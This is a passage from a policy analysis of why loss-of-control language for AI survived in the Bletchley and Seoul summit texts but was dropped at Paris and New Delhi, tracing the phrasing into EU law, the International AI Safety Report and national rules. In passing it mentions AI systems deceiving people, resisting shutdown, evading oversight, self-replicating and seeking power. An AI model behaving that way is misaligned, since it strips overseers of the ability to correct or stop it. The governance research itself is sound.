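Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea, though, and this may have mattered more than the agenda. Both texts with loss-of-control language came from summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted, and neither later summit had a British chair. But Britain also co-chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, and the declaration from that session contained nothing on control. It seems to have helped to have a host who cared about the subject, but that wasn't enough to guarantee the language.

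The early summits gave hosts wide freedom to set the agenda. Velasco and colleagues wanted to limit that freedom by having the previous, current and next hosts plan together over several years. A committee of countries that lead in advanced AI would have decided the part of the agenda on governing advanced AI. France would then have had to discuss its plans with the hosts of the Seoul summit before dropping the subject.

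### The change of government in Washington

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. If this caused the omission in Paris, drafts written before that date should have contained language on control that later drafts did not.

No known draft of the Paris summit statement mentions loss of control. France had left it off its list of AI's risks eight weeks before Trump's inauguration. The draft of 30 January, ten days after the inauguration, does not mention it, and neither does the version of the Élysée statement that EU officials circulated on 7 February. France could have started anticipating Trump's wishes after his election, but its themes predated the election. It also kept most of the language that American officials reportedly wanted removed, so it does not seem to have been following their instructions.

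Only a press report of the December draft is public. If the draft itself turns out to include a sentence on control, the case against Washington will be much stronger.

American pressure explains the New Delhi text better than the Paris one. By the time of New Delhi, the American government disliked the vocabulary of AI safety, India wanted its signature, and a phrase that omitted "safe" had replaced the agreed "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the Paris text had already left out loss of control. American pressure could therefore explain why the New Delhi text went further in dropping safety language, but it is not needed to explain why loss of control was missing.

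### Wider membership

The summit texts do not closely follow the usual pattern, in which governments can put less in a text when more of them have to agree on it. The leaders in Seoul, the smallest group, wrote nothing about control, while the ministers, with more than twice as many signatories, wrote the most.

The growth in membership between Seoul and Paris is also smaller than it looks. Many of the additional signatories in Paris were EU members signing in their own names, although the EU had already joined both earlier texts that mentioned the hazard. The signatories divide up like this:

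| | Countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministers' statement | Other EU members | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| New Delhi | 28 | 21 | 41 |

The 13 newcomers in Paris included Norway, Thailand, Morocco and the Vatican. None is known to have objected to language on loss of control. One may have, or France may have left the subject out to make signing easier for them, but the other 45 of the 58 countries had already accepted such language, either themselves or through the EU.

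Membership is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi, where the newcomers included Russia, Iran and Cuba. Many of the 41 probably had little influence on the text, since India had settled it at least ten days before the summit closed and was still collecting signatures at the end. But Indian officials may well have chosen wording they expected almost any government to accept.

China accepted the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the Seoul statement, so a later host may have avoided the Seoul wording because it needed China's signature. That does not explain why France and India also avoided the Bletchley wording, unless China had changed its mind since 2023, and there is no public sign of that.

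### Doubts about the evidence

The French organisers were openly sceptical. Anne Bouverot said there was no current evidence that an AI system could escape human control. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality" through a week of showing its practical uses, with an emphasis on artists and young people.

Doubts about loss of control would not explain why the drafters of the Paris text also left out cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and routine human oversight, since none of these concerns depends on believing in rogue AI. Ministers in Seoul, including France's, also had doubts, but they responded by hedging and asking for more data. Between the two summits, the published evidence of AI systems deceiving people grew stronger.

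India's case is odder. Its 2025 national AI guidelines address loss of control, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). They call for human approval when an AI system would otherwise take critical actions by itself, and they cover testing whether people can stop or override a system. Yet a few months later India hosted a summit whose declaration did not mention loss of control. Disbelief is an unlikely reason for the omission, since the government had included the hazard in its own guidance. It may have wanted the broadest possible support for the declaration, or thought of the summit as being about development.

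### Causes that overlap

For Paris, the host's agenda is the explanation that best fits the dates. But it cannot be cleanly separated from French doubts about the evidence, because officials who considered loss of control science fiction also chose the summit's themes. Their wish to attract more countries may also have influenced that choice.

The possible causes all favored leaving loss of control out of the New Delhi declaration. India's priorities were access and development, the American government was hostile to talk of safety, there were many newcomers, and the Paris statement was a recent precedent for omitting the subject. Any two of these might have been enough. India's earlier drafts and other governments' comments could show which mattered, but they are not public.

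Four summits are also too few to treat as an experiment. In the nine months between Seoul and Paris, the host, the agenda, the membership and the US administration all changed.

### The Bletchley phrase in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the Bletchley wording in Recital 110, one of its explanatory paragraphs. The recital lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

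Those 14 words appear in the same order in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital does not name the Declaration, but such an awkward phrase is very unlikely to have been written independently.

The recital goes further than the Declaration by separately mentioning models that copy themselves or train other models, and by saying that a model's autonomy and access to tools affect the risks.

A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but only the articles create duties. Article 55 of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, which is the subject of the recital. Their developers must carry out adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and report serious incidents, or face fines.

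The more detailed code of practice that accompanies these duties defines loss of control and lists its possible sources, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes in full. They include "misalignment with human intent or values", deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour". Britain's draft declaration of October 2023 had described AI systems that seek more influence, but governments cut this before Bletchley. EU officials and experts later included the idea in the code, which has more practical force than any declaration.

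Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only the companies that sign it, and that the EU has since given up the power to extend a code to everyone else. But the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has contracted METR to help with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the summits. Velasco and colleagues wrote just before the Paris summit that the code built on commitments from earlier summits. The recital shows that European lawmakers found the Bletchley phrase useful, but the EU had wanted a focus on loss of control before the Bletchley summit began, so it might have written similar rules anyway.

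### The science report

The other main place the wording survived is the International AI Safety Report. A British government statement to Parliament lists the original "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, among the initiatives connected with the Bletchley summit.

Governments gave the report more support in Seoul. According to the texts the Australian government reprinted, the leaders intended to use such assessments "to guide and align" their policies. The ministers noted the interim edition and resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports about AI risk. This was an unusually strong promise for them, and they resolved to do nothing else in their statement.

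Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, although one new edition came out shortly before the Paris summit and another in time for New Delhi. The 2025 edition defined loss of control, and the 2026 edition tightened the definition and assessed how close AI systems were to causing it. The report's assessment became more exact in the same year that governments removed the last mention of risk from their summit texts.

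Loss-of-control language survived in the International AI Safety Report partly because researchers, led by Yoshua Bengio, write the report. They can state that experts disagree about a hazard, whereas diplomats who disagree about one often have to leave it out of a declaration.

The report's definition has also spread. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and four colleagues, uses it as one of two starting points for applying safety engineering methods to AI. Schwab and colleagues drew on the report to decide which national rules counted as dealing with loss of control.

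### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and in 19 countries and territories that have no frontier developer, including Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States, China and everything to do with defence. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 provisions.

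The search was specifically for provisions on loss of control, defined broadly to include systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. A provision on any of these counted even if the rest of the document was about AI in general.

Only 11 provisions on assessing risks mention loss of control, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Five of the 11 apply before a model's release, all from the EU. Of 136 provisions on testing AI systems or checking claims about them, four concern whether people can stop or override a system. Three of those are in one document from New South Wales, Australia, and the fourth is from India.

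South Korea co-hosted the summit with the strongest wording and has since passed one of the very few binding laws outside the EU on AI developers. That law does not mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

Where jurisdictions do restrict AI systems that could escape control, they do it in quite different ways:

- The United Arab Emirates has ethics guidance against AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.
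- New South Wales wants limits on self-replication, and kill switches that work in real time.
- India wants people to approve critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed under certain conditions.

No two of these rules share a threshold or trigger. None of the 127 prohibitions in the study, on loss of control or anything else, specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies. The ministers in Seoul had planned to work on this question.

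There is also little sign that the summits produced these rules. The New South Wales framework includes questions about whether a system deceives people or resists being shut down. These resemble the Seoul paragraph, and Australia had joined the Seoul statement, but the researchers did not trace where each rule came from. The Emirates, which account for nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions related to loss of control, adopted AI ethics principles in 2022, before the first summit.

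Schwab and colleagues checked the text of the one binding international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, and found nothing on loss of control.

### Does non-binding wording matter?

A government gives up almost nothing by signing a non-binding text, so perhaps it loses almost nothing when the next text leaves something out. The evidence for this is fairly good. The plan for severe-risk thresholds lapsed within nine months of the ministers agreeing to it. After Paris, the EU's law remained in force, the science report kept coming out and India included loss of control in its own guidelines, all without needing another sentence in a summit declaration.

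Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, says that international agreements cannot bind an American government that considers sovereignty over its AI industry a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI models within their borders. If he is right, a sentence about AI systems evading oversight would have achieved little in Paris, since neither Washington nor the companies would have had to act on it.

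The opposite view is that agreed language gives later negotiators a starting point, and Recital 110 is the best evidence for it. European lawmakers needed a short description of the hazard, and 28 countries and the EU had already approved one. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect this to happen more widely, with voluntary commitments gradually becoming shared methods and standards that work much like regulation.

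They also give examples of non-binding documents that people obey. An expert on Japan told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government checks whether its suppliers follow it. Financial regulators in several countries have issued guidance on AI that creates no legal duty, but a bank that ignores it can expect questions at its next inspection.

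This works because the regulator and the bank will keep meeting. Summit signatories have no inspector, and the closest equivalent is the next summit, where a host can ask what became of the last text's promises. Dropping a subject from the next text has a practical effect even when the words had no legal force, because it removes the occasion to ask about it. In Paris, governments "noted" the companies' safety commitments and did not report on their own plan for thresholds.

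Future negotiators would also have less agreed text to draw on. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wanted governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on verifiable prohibitions, including some on loss of control. Schwab and colleagues concluded in August that anyone negotiating such an agreement would struggle to find national rules to build on for the gravest risks. Even a non-binding paragraph that 27 countries and the EU have accepted is therefore useful.

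The Seoul paragraph has not expired, and negotiators can still quote it, but it is weaker because many governments never agreed to it. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 43, including China and Brazil, have not accepted the Seoul paragraph, either directly or through the EU.

Restoring the word "safe" would be easier than restoring the language on control. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus in 2024, so a drafter can point out that no government objected at the time. The summit texts contain no comparable UN phrase about control. The Bletchley phrase is the only summit wording on control that both the United States and China have accepted, and the American administration that accepted it has since left office.
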